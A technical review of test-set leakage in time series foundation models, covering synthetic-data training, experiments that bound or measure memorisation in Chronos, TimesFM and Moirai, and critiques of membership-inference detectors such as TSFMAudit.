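| Recorded share | Moirai-Small | Chronos-T5-Mini |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.830 | 0.779 |
| 75% | 0.685 | 0.794 |
| 50% | 0.710 | 0.772 |
| 25% | 0.775 | 0.780 |
| 0% | 0.733 | 0.899 |

The best mixture lowered the CRPS by about 7% for Moirai and 14% for Chronos compared with synthetic data alone. If the filtering of GIFT-Eval Pretrain worked, these gains involved no direct leakage, yet they are about as large as the gap between TempoPFN and the best current models. A synthetic-only model's deficit therefore does not measure how much its rivals gained from leakage.

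Training on data from the same domain can greatly improve transport forecasts. On medium-length forecasts, Chronos had a CRPS of 1.12 when trained only on synthetic data and 0.66 when trained on recorded data, 16% of which was five-minute traffic data. Similarly, Oreshkin and colleagues' results show the original Moirai-Large with a 17% lower CRPS on transport than PatchTST trained on synthetic data from SarSim0. Moirai's lead could come from the leaked test datasets or from the other traffic data in its corpus, and comparing it with a model trained on synthetic data cannot show which.

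The exact ratios are less certain. Moirai did worse with 25% recordings than with none, which is hard to explain as a general pattern. Each ratio used one fixed sample of series, so repeating the training could not show how much the score depended on the sample. Hourly energy data also made up 56% of the recordings, and this lack of variety may be why Moirai did so badly when trained on recordings alone.

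For Chronos, Nagpal and colleagues report that training on the even mixture gave a MASE 3.1% lower than training on recordings alone, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 5.3%. They treated three runs on the same 97 tasks as 291 observations. If the three runs ranked the tasks almost identically, the interval should be about 1.7 times as wide and would include zero. Moirai's gain over recordings alone, 17.5% in CRPS, is large enough that its interval would still exclude zero after the same correction.

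### A test with private retail data

Olivares, Wolff and colleagues (2025) used private data for the same purpose in *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models*. "Cross-frequency" means training one model on daily, weekly, monthly and other series together. The Amazon team rebuilt four networks (NBEATS, MQCNN, PatchTST and Chronos-Bolt) in a common framework and trained them on 1.58 billion retail demand series and some synthetic ones. They then tested the networks on 15 public datasets from the M1, M3, M4 and Tourism forecasting competitions, which together contain more than 100,000 series.

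Olivares and colleagues compared the networks with an automatic ARIMA model and with SiCoUM, which averages four classical models. Both statistical methods fit each test series separately. They report that the statistical methods were best on 11 of the 15 datasets, with a weighted CRPS 8.2% lower and a weighted MASE 20% lower than the best foundation models.

The paper's own results table supports a weaker conclusion. On six datasets, at least one of the four networks had a lower CRPS than both statistical methods, sometimes by only 0.001, so the statistical methods won on at most nine. The 8.2% figure seems to be calculated from a "Best" column that does not always contain the best network's score. For monthly M4 data, the column lists 0.101, although PatchTST scored 0.095.

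The MASE results contradict the text more clearly. The text states that no neural model had the lowest MASE on any dataset, but in the table PatchTST beats both statistical methods on nine of the 15. Weighted by the number of series in each dataset, the average MASE is 0.78 for PatchTST and 0.82 for SiCoUM. The safest reading is that networks without exposure to the competitions were roughly level with good classical methods. The SarSim0 results are consistent with this, since on the same competitions PatchTST had a weighted CRPS of 0.097 and automatic ARIMA 0.096.

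The study also tested released models, including a version of TimesFM that had been trained on all of M4. Its CRPS was 20% lower than SiCoUM's on the five M4 datasets, as a geometric mean, and 4% higher on the other ten, which Oreshkin and colleagues list as absent from its training corpus. Leakage would produce this pattern. However, a small Chronos-Bolt model that had also been trained on M4 data was 6% worse than SiCoUM on the same five datasets, so training on a dataset does not guarantee an advantage on it.

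Olivares and colleagues describe the sources of their private corpus, such as grocery delivery and cashierless shops, but they released code only for the statistical methods, so outsiders can check those methods but not the corpus. Direct leakage is unlikely, because shop demand is not competition data. Indirect leakage also looks unlikely. The paper does not give the records' dates, but no series is longer than about six years, so records that run up to 2024 or later would begin around the time of the M4 competition in 2018 or after it.

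The corpus is also a poor guide to what clean training can achieve in general, because it covers only retail, while the competitions include economic, demographic and financial series. Adding synthetic series lowered the CRPS of NBEATS by 7%, from 0.116 to 0.108, although the corpus already contained more than a billion recorded series. The retail data evidently lacked patterns that simple formulas can generate.

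### What a no-leakage guarantee covers

Oreshkin and colleagues write that their models generalise under a "strict no-leakage guarantee". The claim is sound for direct leakage if the program works as described. It also covers indirect leakage, because the formulas use no recorded data. Private data cannot rule out indirect leakage as firmly.

The guarantee does not cover the designer's choices. A designer can try many versions of a generator and keep the one that does best on the benchmark's data, as Datadog did with Toto 2.0's training mixture. Choosing one of 1,000 versions conveys at most about ten bits of information, far too few to store a test series. But the choice can favour a generator whose cycles, spikes and noise happen to suit that benchmark, and the score will then overstate how well the model does elsewhere.

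TempoPFN has several such links to GIFT-Eval. Moroshan and colleagues took the range of forecast lengths for training from the benchmark and based the pattern of missing values on its statistics. They also used GIFT-Eval scores to compare generators and network designs. Of the four designs trained at full length, the published one has the lowest CRPS, at 0.533 against 0.537 to 0.540 for the others. This gain of about 1% is roughly twice the typical gap between neighbours in GIFT-Eval's top ten.

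The TempoPFN paper reports that its model does badly on several GIFT-Eval datasets with more than one seasonal cycle. On long forecasts of 15-minute electricity data, for example, its CRPS is 1.010, against 0.656 for TiRex. A generator tuned closely to the benchmark would probably not have left such a gap. But the paper also suggests adding generators with several seasonal cycles, and a version that did so would owe part of its design to GIFT-Eval's results. The paper's tests on two other benchmarks only partly address this problem, since fev-bench shares some datasets with GIFT-Eval.

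Oreshkin and colleagues answer the objection by justifying each setting without reference to test scores. They chose seasonal periods from 0 to 52 because these cover common calendar cycles, and they drew values uniformly from a range when they had no particular reason to prefer one. They also retrained NBEATS with ten altered settings. The CRPS stayed between 0.598 and 0.604, and several variants beat the default's 0.602, which suggests that the researchers had not picked the default settings for their GIFT-Eval score.

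However, the ten variants changed only the weights and poles of the basic rule. All of them kept the combination of fast and slow cycles, even though removing it raised PatchTST's CRPS by 12%. The pairs of cycles, such as 24 with 7, come from general knowledge of hourly and daily data, but much of the benchmark follows the same patterns.

In time series classification, *MantisV2* (Feofanov, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier whose encoder was trained on 100,000 synthetic CauKer series reached 78.8% accuracy on the UCR archive, a standard collection of 128 datasets. Training on the same number of recorded series, without any UCR data, gave 78.3%, and training on the original corpus of 1.89 million series, which overlapped with UCR's training sets, gave 79.2%. The overlap therefore brought little benefit, if any. But Feofanov and colleagues also evaluated all their design choices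 on UCR, so the final model's UCR score is not independent of the benchmark, even though the model was trained without UCR data.

Fitting a generator to recordings would weaken the guarantee further. If a program estimated each city's daily load curve from public data and then added noise, its output would be synthetic but would still contain information from the recordings. If the recordings included the test period, information from the test data would enter the corpus. Neither TempoPFN nor SarSim0 fits its generators this way, and readers can confirm this only because the designers describe the generators in detail.

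Outsiders can check synthetic training data for signs of fitting when developers publish the data or the code that generates it. Moroshan and colleagues released all of TempoPFN's generating and training code. They report that the TabPFN-TS developers did not release their synthetic training data, so outsiders cannot check it. Oreshkin and colleagues carefully list SarSim0's settings, but their paper is inconsistent about one of them. Their table pairs a non-seasonal series with one of period 3, while their explanation gives the period as 4, so anyone rebuilding the simulator from the paper would have to guess which they used.

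## How much exposure it takes to change a score

Measuring a leak by retraining requires training a model twice. Yang and colleagues instead used the released Chronos models unchanged and put an upper limit on how much training on certain series could have improved the models' forecasts of those series. A test that finds no leakage may have missed a large effect, and an upper limit shows how large that effect could be.

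In a second experiment, they added copies of series to a training corpus and counted how many exposures a model needed before it forecast those series noticeably better. This helps explain why the limit from the first experiment is low.

### Rain gauges inside and outside the corpus

The Chronos corpus includes daily records from the US Historical Climatology Network (USHCN), a set of stations chosen for their long, reliable records. Thousands of other American gauges report to the same government archive but are not in the corpus. Yang and colleagues took 300 windows from USHCN gauges and 300 from the others, all from 2010 to 2014. Each 576-day window has 512 days of history followed by 64 days to forecast.

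The study compared the USHCN windows with the released training files day by day, after converting hundredths of an inch to tenths of a millimetre. Every value matched in 299 windows. The files lacked one day of the remaining window, so the study excluded that window. The evidence that the other gauges were absent from the training corpus is weaker, because the study checked only the list of datasets. If the corpus held an unlisted copy of those records, the two groups of gauges would differ less in exposure than the study assumed.

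They also compared the groups without a model, using simple properties of the rainfall such as the share of dry days. They had decided beforehand to reject any comparison in which a single property separated the groups with an AUROC above 0.60. Windows recorded after the release of Chronos failed this check, so they did not use those windows to set the limit. In the remaining comparisons, the highest AUROC was 0.535.

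### Why MASE was useless here

About 73% of the days are dry, so a model's median forecast is zero on most days. When that forecast is zero, the error is the amount of rain that fell, whichever model made the forecast. Forecasting zero for every day would give an average MASE of 0.6398 on this data, the same as the Chronos model with 46 million parameters. The smallest Chronos model (20 million parameters) had exactly the same MASE as each larger one on at least 97% of windows.

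The other usual measures were little better. A quantile-based score changed only in the third decimal place between model sizes. CRPS varied with the model, but its correlation with a simple measure of rainfall was 0.997.

Yang and colleagues therefore used token cross-entropy, the loss that Chronos minimises in training, summed over the 64 forecast days and an end marker. They acknowledge that they chose it after seeing how MASE behaved. The choice was still sensible, because MASE hardly differed between a small model and one 35 times its size, so it could not show what either model had learned from its corpus.

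### From a raw gap to an upper limit

Cross-entropy was higher on the USHCN windows than on the others at all four model sizes. It should have been lower if training on a gauge's record had helped. For the 46-million-parameter model, it averaged 139.69 on the USHCN windows and 134.65 on the others.

That does not rule out a benefit from training, because USHCN gauges may record rain that is harder to forecast, which could hide the benefit. Yang and colleagues resampled the stations 10,000 times and got a 95% interval from −5.65 to 16.05. The largest benefit from leakage within that interval, −5.65, is 4.2% of the other gauges' average, before any correction for how hard the rain is to forecast.

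To correct for difficulty, they calculated for each window

*d* = average daily rain in the 64 forecast days ÷ average day-to-day change in the 512 days of history.

This is the MASE of an all-zero forecast, and it was 5.2% higher for the USHCN gauges. They then fitted the equation

cross-entropy = *α* + *β* × (1 if the gauge is in the corpus, otherwise 0) + *γd* + error,

in which *β* is the gap between windows of equal difficulty. For the 46-million model, *β* was 3.15, with an interval from −6.46 to 12.89. The limit rose to 4.8% even though the gap shrank, because the whole interval moved towards the side that favours leakage. Across the four sizes the limit was 4.8% to 5.2%, or 5.2% to 5.7% when they resampled nearby gauges together to allow for shared storms.

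A benefit of 4.8% would mean that the model gave the observed values about 10% more probability on average.

These limits rest on three assumptions:

- Cross-entropy changes in a straight line with *d*.
- The two groups cover similar ranges of *d*, so the equation compares like with like.
- Nothing except *d* makes one group harder to forecast than the other.

The third is the hardest to defend. Yang and colleagues tried three other measures of difficulty, and all gave lower limits, between 0.8% and 3.3%. But the corrected gap remained positive under every measure. Training on a record should not make it harder to forecast, so the remaining gap is either chance or a difference in difficulty that the correction missed. If the gap comes entirely from missed difficulty, the 46-million model's limit should be about 7% instead of 4.8%.

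The study was also not very sensitive. It had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap equal to 11.5% of the other gauges' average. It could easily have missed a benefit of 8%, and the main evidence against such a benefit is that the observed gap was in the opposite direction.

### Five models as a control

Yang and colleagues ran the same comparison on five models whose published corpus descriptions list no USHCN data: two sizes of Moirai, two versions of TimesFM, and Lag-Llama. Both groups of gauges should be equally new to these models, so any gap should come from differences between the gauges.

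All five models also did worse on the USHCN windows. Each model has its own kind of loss, so Yang and colleagues expressed the gaps in standard deviations. The gaps were 0.060 to 0.141 for the controls and 0.070 to 0.079 for Chronos. On average, Chronos did slightly better on the USHCN gauges than expected from the controls, by 0.026 standard deviations, or about 1.2% of cross-entropy. The interval includes zero, and its upper end is a benefit of 5.8%.

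This check needs no measure of difficulty, but it assumes that difficult gauges affect the other models as they affect Chronos. That is doubtful for TimesFM, because *d* explains 71% of the variation in its loss and at most 21% of the variation in any other model's loss. The hint of a benefit also depends heavily on Lag-Llama. After correcting for *d*, the average difference is 0.022 standard deviations with Lag-Llama and 0.009 without it.

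The two methods make different assumptions but arrive at similar limits, which makes a figure of 5% to 6% more credible than either method alone would. However, both groups of gauges recorded storms that other series in the corpus also recorded, so the limit excludes indirect leakage and general familiarity with American weather. It does include anything Chronos learned from the same gauge in other years, and USHCN records average about 106 years.

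### Planting copies at known doses

For the second experiment, Yang and colleagues built a small corpus of 8,000 ordinary rain windows from gauges they had not used in the first. To these they added series related to 180 chosen windows, in three forms:

- exact copies of the chosen window;
- near-duplicates, which have a correlation of 0.99 with it;
- blends, which average it with another window, giving it a weight between 0.3 and 0.7, much as TSMixup does.

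Each form appeared 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 times, with ten windows chosen for each combination of form and count. Each released model was then trained further for ten passes over the corpus, which exposed it to each planted series 10 to 320 times.

Training on rain improves a model's forecasts of rain in general, so the chosen windows were compared with 400 windows that were never planted. A dose counted as detectable if at least four of the ten chosen windows each improved more than 95% of the unplanted ones did, or if the chosen windows improved significantly more on average.

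The table gives the lowest detectable dose, in exposures. For two models, Yang and colleagues also scored the windows after each pass, so they could observe doses below ten exposures.

| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46 million | 20 | None | None |
| Chronos, 709 million | 20 (8 when scored after each pass) | None | None |
| TimesFM 1.0, 200 million | 10 (9 when scored after each pass) | 40 (16) | 20 (24) |
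| TimesFM 2.0, 500 million | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | None | 10, but not at higher doses |
| Moirai small | None | None | None |

The effect was large once it appeared. In the smaller Chronos model, exact copies lowered cross-entropy by 2.2% more than ordinary training did after 10 exposures, and by 17% more after 20. These figures are rough because they average only ten windows, and two of those accounted for about two thirds of the improvement at 20 exposures.

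Moirai's result is harder to explain. Yang and colleagues had trained it at a tenth of Chronos's learning rate, because a higher rate damaged its forecasts of ordinary rain. They still found no effect when they repeated the run at the higher rate, or when they scored the model with TimesFM's loss. They could not train the large Moirai stably at any rate they tried, so the result applies only to the small one.

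TimesFM was the only model family to learn clearly from both near-duplicates and blends. Yang and colleagues suggest that its loss may be the reason. A model trained on a near-copy of a series can reproduce much of what follows, and TimesFM's loss is small when a forecast is almost right, whereas Chronos's loss depends on the probability assigned to the correct bin.

Their method for making near-duplicates may have made this worse for Chronos. By the formula in their appendix, a day that is dry in both component series ends up below zero by about 13% of the average daily rain. Unless they restored the zeros afterwards, many dry days would probably fall into a different bin from the original's. The near-duplicate's input to Chronos would then be quite different from the original's, even though the two series look very similar on a chart. Finding no effect here is therefore weak evidence that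 Chronos is immune to indirect leakage.

Four membership detectors gave results consistent with these tests. They could not tell the USHCN windows from the others in the first experiment, but easily recognised exact copies after 320 exposures. The same was true of a measure of how far a model's weights move in further training, which Yang and colleagues took from the method in *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026).

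### How often Chronos saw each day

The thresholds become informative when set against the number of exposures in the original training. Yang and colleagues estimated this from the settings in *Chronos* (2024), the paper that introduced the model:

1. Training ran for 200,000 steps, each on 256 stretches of up to 576 values. Nine in ten stretches came from a stock of 10 million TSMixup series, so training drew on each of these about 4.6 times.
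2. A third of the TSMixup series contain only one recording, and 1 in 28 of those recordings comes from USHCN. That gives about 119,000 unmixed pieces of USHCN data.
3. The USHCN data has 6,090 series with an average length of 38,653 days. Spread over all of them, the unmixed pieces show each day to the model about 1.2 times. Each day also appears in about six blends.

A particular 576-day window is expected to appear whole, with the same first and last day, 0.0018 times per training, or once in 551 trainings. The planted copies were whole windows, so the smaller Chronos model needed 20 exposures of a kind that its original training almost never provided. Counting by days instead gives one exposure, which is still far below 20.

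The estimate depends on assumptions about the sampling, such as that every part of a record is equally likely to be drawn. Exposure must also have been uneven around the average of 1.2. The 119,000 pieces average 1,088 days each, for a total of about 130 million days, while the USHCN data has 235 million. With random placement and some overlap, more than half of the days would never appear unmixed, and the rest would appear about three times on average. Many of the 299 matched windows may therefore have had no unmixed exposure in their forecast period. If only half of the windows benefited, their benefit could be as high as about 10% even if the average across all windows were limited to 5%.

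Chronos also learns to predict only the last 64 days of a 576-day stretch, using the rest as history. A given day was therefore an unmixed prediction target about 0.13 times on average.

Yang and colleagues detected no memorisation after a single exposure to a whole window. Of ten windows, one stood out for the larger Chronos model and none for TimesFM 1.0. With so few windows, the true share that would stand out could be as high as 45% for Chronos and 31% for TimesFM.

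The thresholds might be higher in real pretraining, because planted series made up 19% of the small corpus and the models had no later training in which to forget them. Yang and colleagues agree that higher thresholds are likely but have not tested this. Models that make more passes over their training data are closer to their thresholds. TimesFM 1.0 made several passes over its corpus and needed only nine or ten exposures to reach its threshold.

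### One copy of a test set in a language model

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found an effect from a single copy of the test set in the training data. They trained language models from scratch at five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on educational web pages. They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, which contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They kept the total training text for each model size at 20 tokens per parameter, so the copies replaced other text.

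For each number of copies, they fitted the curve

*L* = *E* + *C*₀ × *C*^(−*α*),

where *L* is the cross-entropy per token on the test set and *C* is the amount of computation used in training. The curve falls as computation grows, but never below *E*. Without any copies, *E* was 3.594. With a single copy in the training text, almost every model had a loss below 3.594. By this estimate, one copy helped more than unlimited training on clean text could have.

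That comparison relies on extending a curve far beyond five small models. A floor of 3.594 means that even a perfect model of this kind would give the correct token a probability of about 2.7% on average, which seems too low for mathematical prose. A larger clean model could well fall below that floor. The simpler finding, that one copy lowers the loss, doesn't depend on where the floor is.

With up to about 10 copies of the problems in the training data, the models scored close to clean models, which had never seen the problems. Scores reached their maximum at around 100 copies. Even then, the models had only memorised the solutions. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to the level of the clean models.

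The difference from the rain gauges has several plausible causes:

- **Sensitivity.** Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same 5,000 problems with and without copies in the training text, so differences in difficulty could not hide an effect. Yang and colleagues compared different gauges and could reliably detect only a gap of 11.5%. A single exposure may have lowered Chronos's loss by a few percent without their noticing.
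- **Share of the training data.** One copy of MATH has about 1.4 million tokens, which is 0.2% of the smallest language model's training text and 0.02% of the largest's. At 1.2 exposures per day, the 299 rain windows made up about 0.0007% of the values Chronos saw, a share roughly 30 to 290 times smaller.
- **Training targets.** The language models learned to predict every token of the copied text, whereas Chronos rarely had to predict a given day.
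- **Later training.** Chronos trained on far more data for its size. The 46-million model saw about 640 values per parameter, against 20 tokens for the language models, which left more opportunity to forget.

Other language-model experiments support the second and fourth explanations. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted questions from seven benchmarks into training text. With 7 billion tokens of text, four copies of a question raised accuracy by 5 percentage points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion. But when they trained the smaller model on 15 times the usual amount of text for its size, even 12 copies had no clear effect. Forgetting depended on new data. When they trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, part of the benefit remained.

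*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) used larger models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and randomized which texts were inserted and how often. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy raised accuracy on three of the test sets. The same number of copies generally had less effect in models trained on 500 billion tokens. Text that appeared only in the first quarter of training had no detectable effect on the final model.

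*The Contamination Paradox* explains such results by how much a model can store and how far its overall training loss would fall if it memorised the test set. The fall in loss depends on the test set's share of the training data. This explanation fits the rain gauge results well, but nobody has tested it on forecasting models. Storage capacity did not appear to matter in Chronos pretraining, since the gap did not change consistently from 20 million to 709 million parameters. With so little exposure, there may have been nothing for a larger model to store.

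### Why retraining found much larger effects

In the Moirai experiment, the large model's CRPS was 30% lower with the leak, far more than the limit of 5% or 6%, but Aksu and colleagues were measuring something broader. They removed whole datasets, which also took away every other sensor in the same network. Yang and colleagues left the neighbouring gauges in the corpus and measured what a gauge's own record added. The equivalent test for traffic would be to remove one Seattle sensor and keep the rest.

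The percentages also refer to different measures, cross-entropy for the rain gauges and CRPS for Moirai. A 5% change in one has no fixed equivalent in the other, and on the rain data CRPS depended too much on the weather to give a useful comparison.

Traffic may also be easier to memorise than rain. A road sensor's history contains clues to which sensor and week it comes from, and a model trained on that series can use them to reproduce what happened next. A rain gauge's history is mostly zeros, so it offers fewer such clues. Nobody has separated this effect from the other differences between traffic and rain data, which would require planting both kinds of series in the same model's training data at the same dose.

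The results for Moirai conflict less than they appear to. Yang and colleagues planted copies only in the small model's training data. In the experiment by Aksu and colleagues, that model gained only 1% on average from the leak, and the large gains came from the bigger versions. These have more capacity, but they may also have had far more exposure. Moirai's published schedule ranges from 100,000 training steps for the small model to a million, so if the bigger models drew on the leaked datasets at the same rate, they were trained on them up to ten times as often. Part of the apparent effect of model size could therefore be an effect of repetition.

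Meyer and colleagues trained a small transformer on share prices, and its error during the 2020 crash was about 12% lower with the leak. Repetition may also have helped this model. They chose a small network so that it would quickly learn all it could from its corpus. The benefit also came from correlated indices, which the limit for Chronos excludes.

A similar limit would be most useful for TimesFM, which memorised exact copies within ten exposures, learned from blends and near-duplicates, and went through its original corpus several times. But Yang and colleagues could calculate a limit only where they had the training files and comparable series from outside them. They had both only for Chronos and daily rain.

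## Tests that infer exposure from a model's behaviour

Yang and colleagues could set their limit only because Amazon had released the Chronos training files. When the corpus is confidential, an outsider has to run the model on the dataset and judge whether it behaves as though it had trained on that data. This is hard to judge because nobody has a version of the same model trained without the data to compare it with.

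Membership inference comes from privacy research. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, defined it as deciding whether a record was in a model's training data, given the record and the ability to query the model. Their examples included hospital discharge records, where membership alone reveals something about a patient. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Time-Series Models* (2024) applies the definition to forecasting models, with a patient's ECG as the record. Auditing a benchmark is slightly easier, because a dataset contains many series and the auditor can combine the evidence from all of them.

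### Tests built for language models

Training lowers a model's loss on the examples in its corpus, so the simplest test, described in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), classifies an example as a member of the corpus if its loss is below a threshold. Min-K% refines this test for text by averaging the loss over only the least probable K% of tokens. New text usually contains a few words that are hard to predict, such as a surname or a figure, and training on the text makes those words more probable.

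Some text is easy for any model to predict, so other tests subtract the loss of a reference model that did not train on the text from the target model's loss. The most thorough version, LiRA, trains many "shadow" models to estimate what losses are normal for each example. This requires data similar to the target's corpus and enough computing power to train the shadow models.

In 2024, Oren, Meister and colleagues proposed order tests, which check whether a language model was exposed to a whole benchmark file. The order of the questions in such a file is usually arbitrary, so a model that has not seen the file has a one in 1,000 chance of giving the published order a higher probability than each of 999 random shuffles. The test doesn't carry over well to forecasting, because most forecasting models read one series or one group of related series at a time and so never learn the order of the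 series in a file. Shuffling the values within a series instead would destroy the patterns that forecasts rely on.

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, test for inflated scores instead of membership. They call a model contaminated if it does much better on a benchmark than its results on a similar one would predict. The test has three steps:

1. The tester chooses a reference benchmark, which can be the same questions reworded, new questions of the same kind, or another benchmark for the same skill.
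2. The tester runs a set of other models on both benchmarks and fits a curve that predicts the original score from the reference score.
3. The tester compares the suspect model's actual score with the prediction, and resamples the models and questions to see whether the gap could be chance.

The ConStat paper gives an example in which a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which predicts a score of 37% on the original benchmark. The model actually scores 72% on the original, so the estimated inflation is 35 percentage points. In a test on models deliberately trained on benchmark data, ConStat detected 98% of those that did better on the questions they had trained on than on new ones. The best competing method detected 71%, even though its threshold had been tuned on questions known to be clean.

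ConStat needs only scores, and it can also detect a model whose developers tuned it to the benchmark without training on the test data. With forecasting models, however, it would miss a leak if most of the comparison models trained on the same public archives as the suspect, because the leak would raise all their scores. Domain familiarity can also look like contamination. Toto 2.0 outranks Chronos-2 on Datadog's BOOM but not on GIFT-Eval, so ConStat might well flag Toto on BOOM even if no BOOM data was in its corpus.

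### Why low loss misleads in forecasting

Loss depends on how predictable a series is, as well as on whether the model trained on it. Street lights come on at dusk and go off at dawn, so a model that has never seen a town's street-lighting load could forecast next week's almost perfectly from last month's. A model trained on years of exchange rates would still make large errors on them unless it had memorised their exact path. A loss threshold would wrongly classify the lighting load as training data and the exchange rates as new.

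Differences in difficulty can easily outweigh the effect of training. The Chronos models, for example, had a higher loss on the rain gauges in their corpus than on the others. People cannot recognise a copy by eye either, because, as Qiao and colleagues point out, time series have no intuitive meaning.

### How TSFMAudit works

*TSFMAudit* (May 2026) is the first detector designed for time series foundation models. Li and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *TSFM-Bench*, briefly train the model on the suspect dataset and measure how easily it adapts. They expect a model that was already trained on the data to reduce its loss quickly with little change to its weights.

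1. They take up to 50 series from the dataset and cut them into windows, each with 128 steps of history and 24 steps to forecast. They rescale each window by the mean and standard deviation of its history.
2. They record the model's loss, *ℓ*₀, and then fine-tune it for ten passes. After each pass *t*, they record the new loss, *ℓ*ₜ, and the distance *w*ₜ between the current weights and the original ones.
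3. They calculate the relative drop in loss, *d*ₜ = (*ℓ*₀ − *ℓ*ₜ) ÷ *ℓ*₀, and the adaptation efficiency, *a*ₜ = *d*ₜ ÷ (*w*ₜ + *ε*). The constant *ε* is one millionth and prevents division by zero. (The first formula has a similar constant.)
4. They repeat the procedure with four reference models that have never trained on time series, and compare the three measurements by subtraction and by division.
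5. A logistic regression turns these comparisons into a probability that the dataset was in the corpus.
6. They set the threshold at the highest score of any clean dataset in the validation data, so that the test flags none of those.

Suppose fine-tuning lowers the loss on each of two datasets from 0.50 to 0.40, so *d* is 0.2 for both. If the weights moved by 0.5 for the first dataset and by 2 for the second, the efficiencies are 0.4 and 0.1, which suggests that the model had more prior exposure to the first dataset.

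The reference models are meant to correct for the difficulty of a dataset, since any model adapts quickly to an easy one. Two are small networks with random starting weights, one convolutional and one a transformer. The third combines statistical methods such as exponential smoothing, and the fourth, VisionTS, is a network trained on photographs. The statistical reference has no network to fine-tune, so it is unclear what weight movement means for it.

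The premise also fits partial learning better than full memorisation. A model that could already reproduce a dataset would have little loss left to reduce, so both its drop in loss and its efficiency might be small.

### What its results mean

Li and colleagues tested six models (Chronos, TiRex, TimesFM 2.0, Kairos and two generations of Moirai) on 137 datasets from GIFT-Eval and its pretraining corpus. They report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the test's classifications and the labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. Balanced accuracy averages the share of exposed datasets that the test flags and the share of clean datasets that it clears, so guessing would score 0.5.

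| Method | MCC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TSFMAudit, all four references | 0.125 | 0.603 |
| The same measurements without references | 0.032 | 0.539 |
| Drop in loss alone | 0.055 | 0.522 |
| Loss before fine-tuning | 0.044 | 0.528 |
| Loss divided by a reference model's loss | −0.031 to 0.012 | 0.487 to 0.517 |
| Min-K% adapted to frequencies | 0.004 to 0.015 | 0.490 to 0.512 |

TSFMAudit outperforms the other methods, but its correlation of 0.125 is still very weak. Its balanced accuracy of 0.603 means it flagged exposed datasets about 21 percentage points more often than clean ones. It might have flagged 24% of the exposed datasets and 3% of the clean ones, or 61% and 40%, and the averages don't show which.

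Even with the more favourable pair of rates, the test would have little practical use. About 14% of the datasets were labelled as exposed for Chronos. Out of 100 such datasets, the test would flag about three of the 14 exposed ones and about three of the 86 clean ones, so a flag would be wrong nearly half the time. Among the datasets it cleared, about 11% would still be exposed, only slightly less than the original 14%.

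Li and colleagues also ran the fixed test on TIME, whose datasets date from after the six models were released. The test gave 300 verdicts, one for each model on each of 50 datasets, and 97.3% were "clean". The other eight must have been false alarms, and four of those were for the first Moirai. This is useful evidence that the false-alarm rate is low on that kind of data. It doesn't show that the test can detect exposure, because TIME contains no exposed datasets and a program that always answered "clean" would have scored 100%.

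Choosing a threshold that flags no clean validation dataset also does not rule out false alarms on other clean datasets. If the threshold is the highest of *n* clean scores, another clean dataset of the same kind has a 1 in *n* + 1 chance of scoring above it. The first Moirai had only five datasets labelled clean, and about four fifths of the clean datasets are used for calibration. With four scores, the chance of a false alarm would be one in five.

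The average of the six models' separate MCCs, 0.125, is a fairer figure than the 0.498 that the paper's appendix gives for their pooled verdicts, because the share of datasets labelled as exposed varies widely between models. It is 96% for the first Moirai, 85% for Moirai 2 and Kairos, and only 9% to 14% for the other three. A rule that ignored the data and called every dataset exposed for the first three models and clean for the others would have a pooled MCC of 0.77 on all 822 pairs of model and dataset.

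### Labels taken from developers' documents

The labels come from the developers' own papers, model cards and repositories. A dataset counts as exposed if these documents state that the developer trained on it, and as clean otherwise. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a "clean" label means only that they found no documentary evidence of exposure.

Several of the labels look wrong. TiRex is labelled as exposed to the same 19 datasets as Chronos, although Li and colleagues note that its model card also lists GIFT-Eval Pretrain, the source of most of the 137 datasets. Chronos is labelled clean on ERA5 weather data, although Yang and colleagues report that its corpus included them. The 20 datasets labelled clean for Moirai 2 all come from GIFT-Eval's test collection, and Salesforce trained Moirai 2 on the earlier part of that collection. Li and colleagues define a window as contaminated if the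 series it came from was in the corpus, so by their definition Moirai 2 may have had no clean datasets.

Wrong labels can make a good detector look bad, so TSFMAudit's true performance may be better than 0.125. The labels can also let a scorer do well without detecting exposure. For Moirai 2 and Kairos, they separate GIFT-Eval's pretraining collection from its test collection, and a scorer could learn to tell the two apart by their contents. A classifier that used only the data or the reference models would show how much this affects the results, but the paper has no such baseline. The largest gain from a single reference was for TiRex, where MCC rose from about −0.02 to 0.27, but TiRex's labels are especially doubtful.

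Li and colleagues normalised the datasets and repeated the audit to check whether rescaled copies escape detection. The average MCC hardly changed, at 0.128. But the procedure already rescales every window, so this result was expected. Averaging hourly data into daily data would have been a harder test.

### Doubts about membership tests

Language-model researchers have had more time to find the weaknesses of such tests. Duan and colleagues (2024) compared training text from The Pile with held-out text from the same collection. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of the result, membership tests barely beat guessing in most settings, partly because a model is trained on each text only about once.

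Das and colleagues (2025) explained why membership tests had appeared to work better in earlier studies. WikiMIA, a popular test set, takes its members from Wikipedia text written before 2017 and its non-members from text written after 1 January 2023. A reader can therefore identify an article about a referendum in February 2023 as a non-member from its subject alone. On several published test sets, simple classifiers with no access to the model outperformed the best reported membership tests. Yang and colleagues set aside their post-release rain data for the same reason.

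Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make the more basic objection, in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, that a fair accusation against a developer requires knowing the test's false-positive rate. This is how often the test would flag the dataset if the developer had trained the model without it. Measuring that rate would require training such models, which outsiders cannot do without the corpus and the training recipe.

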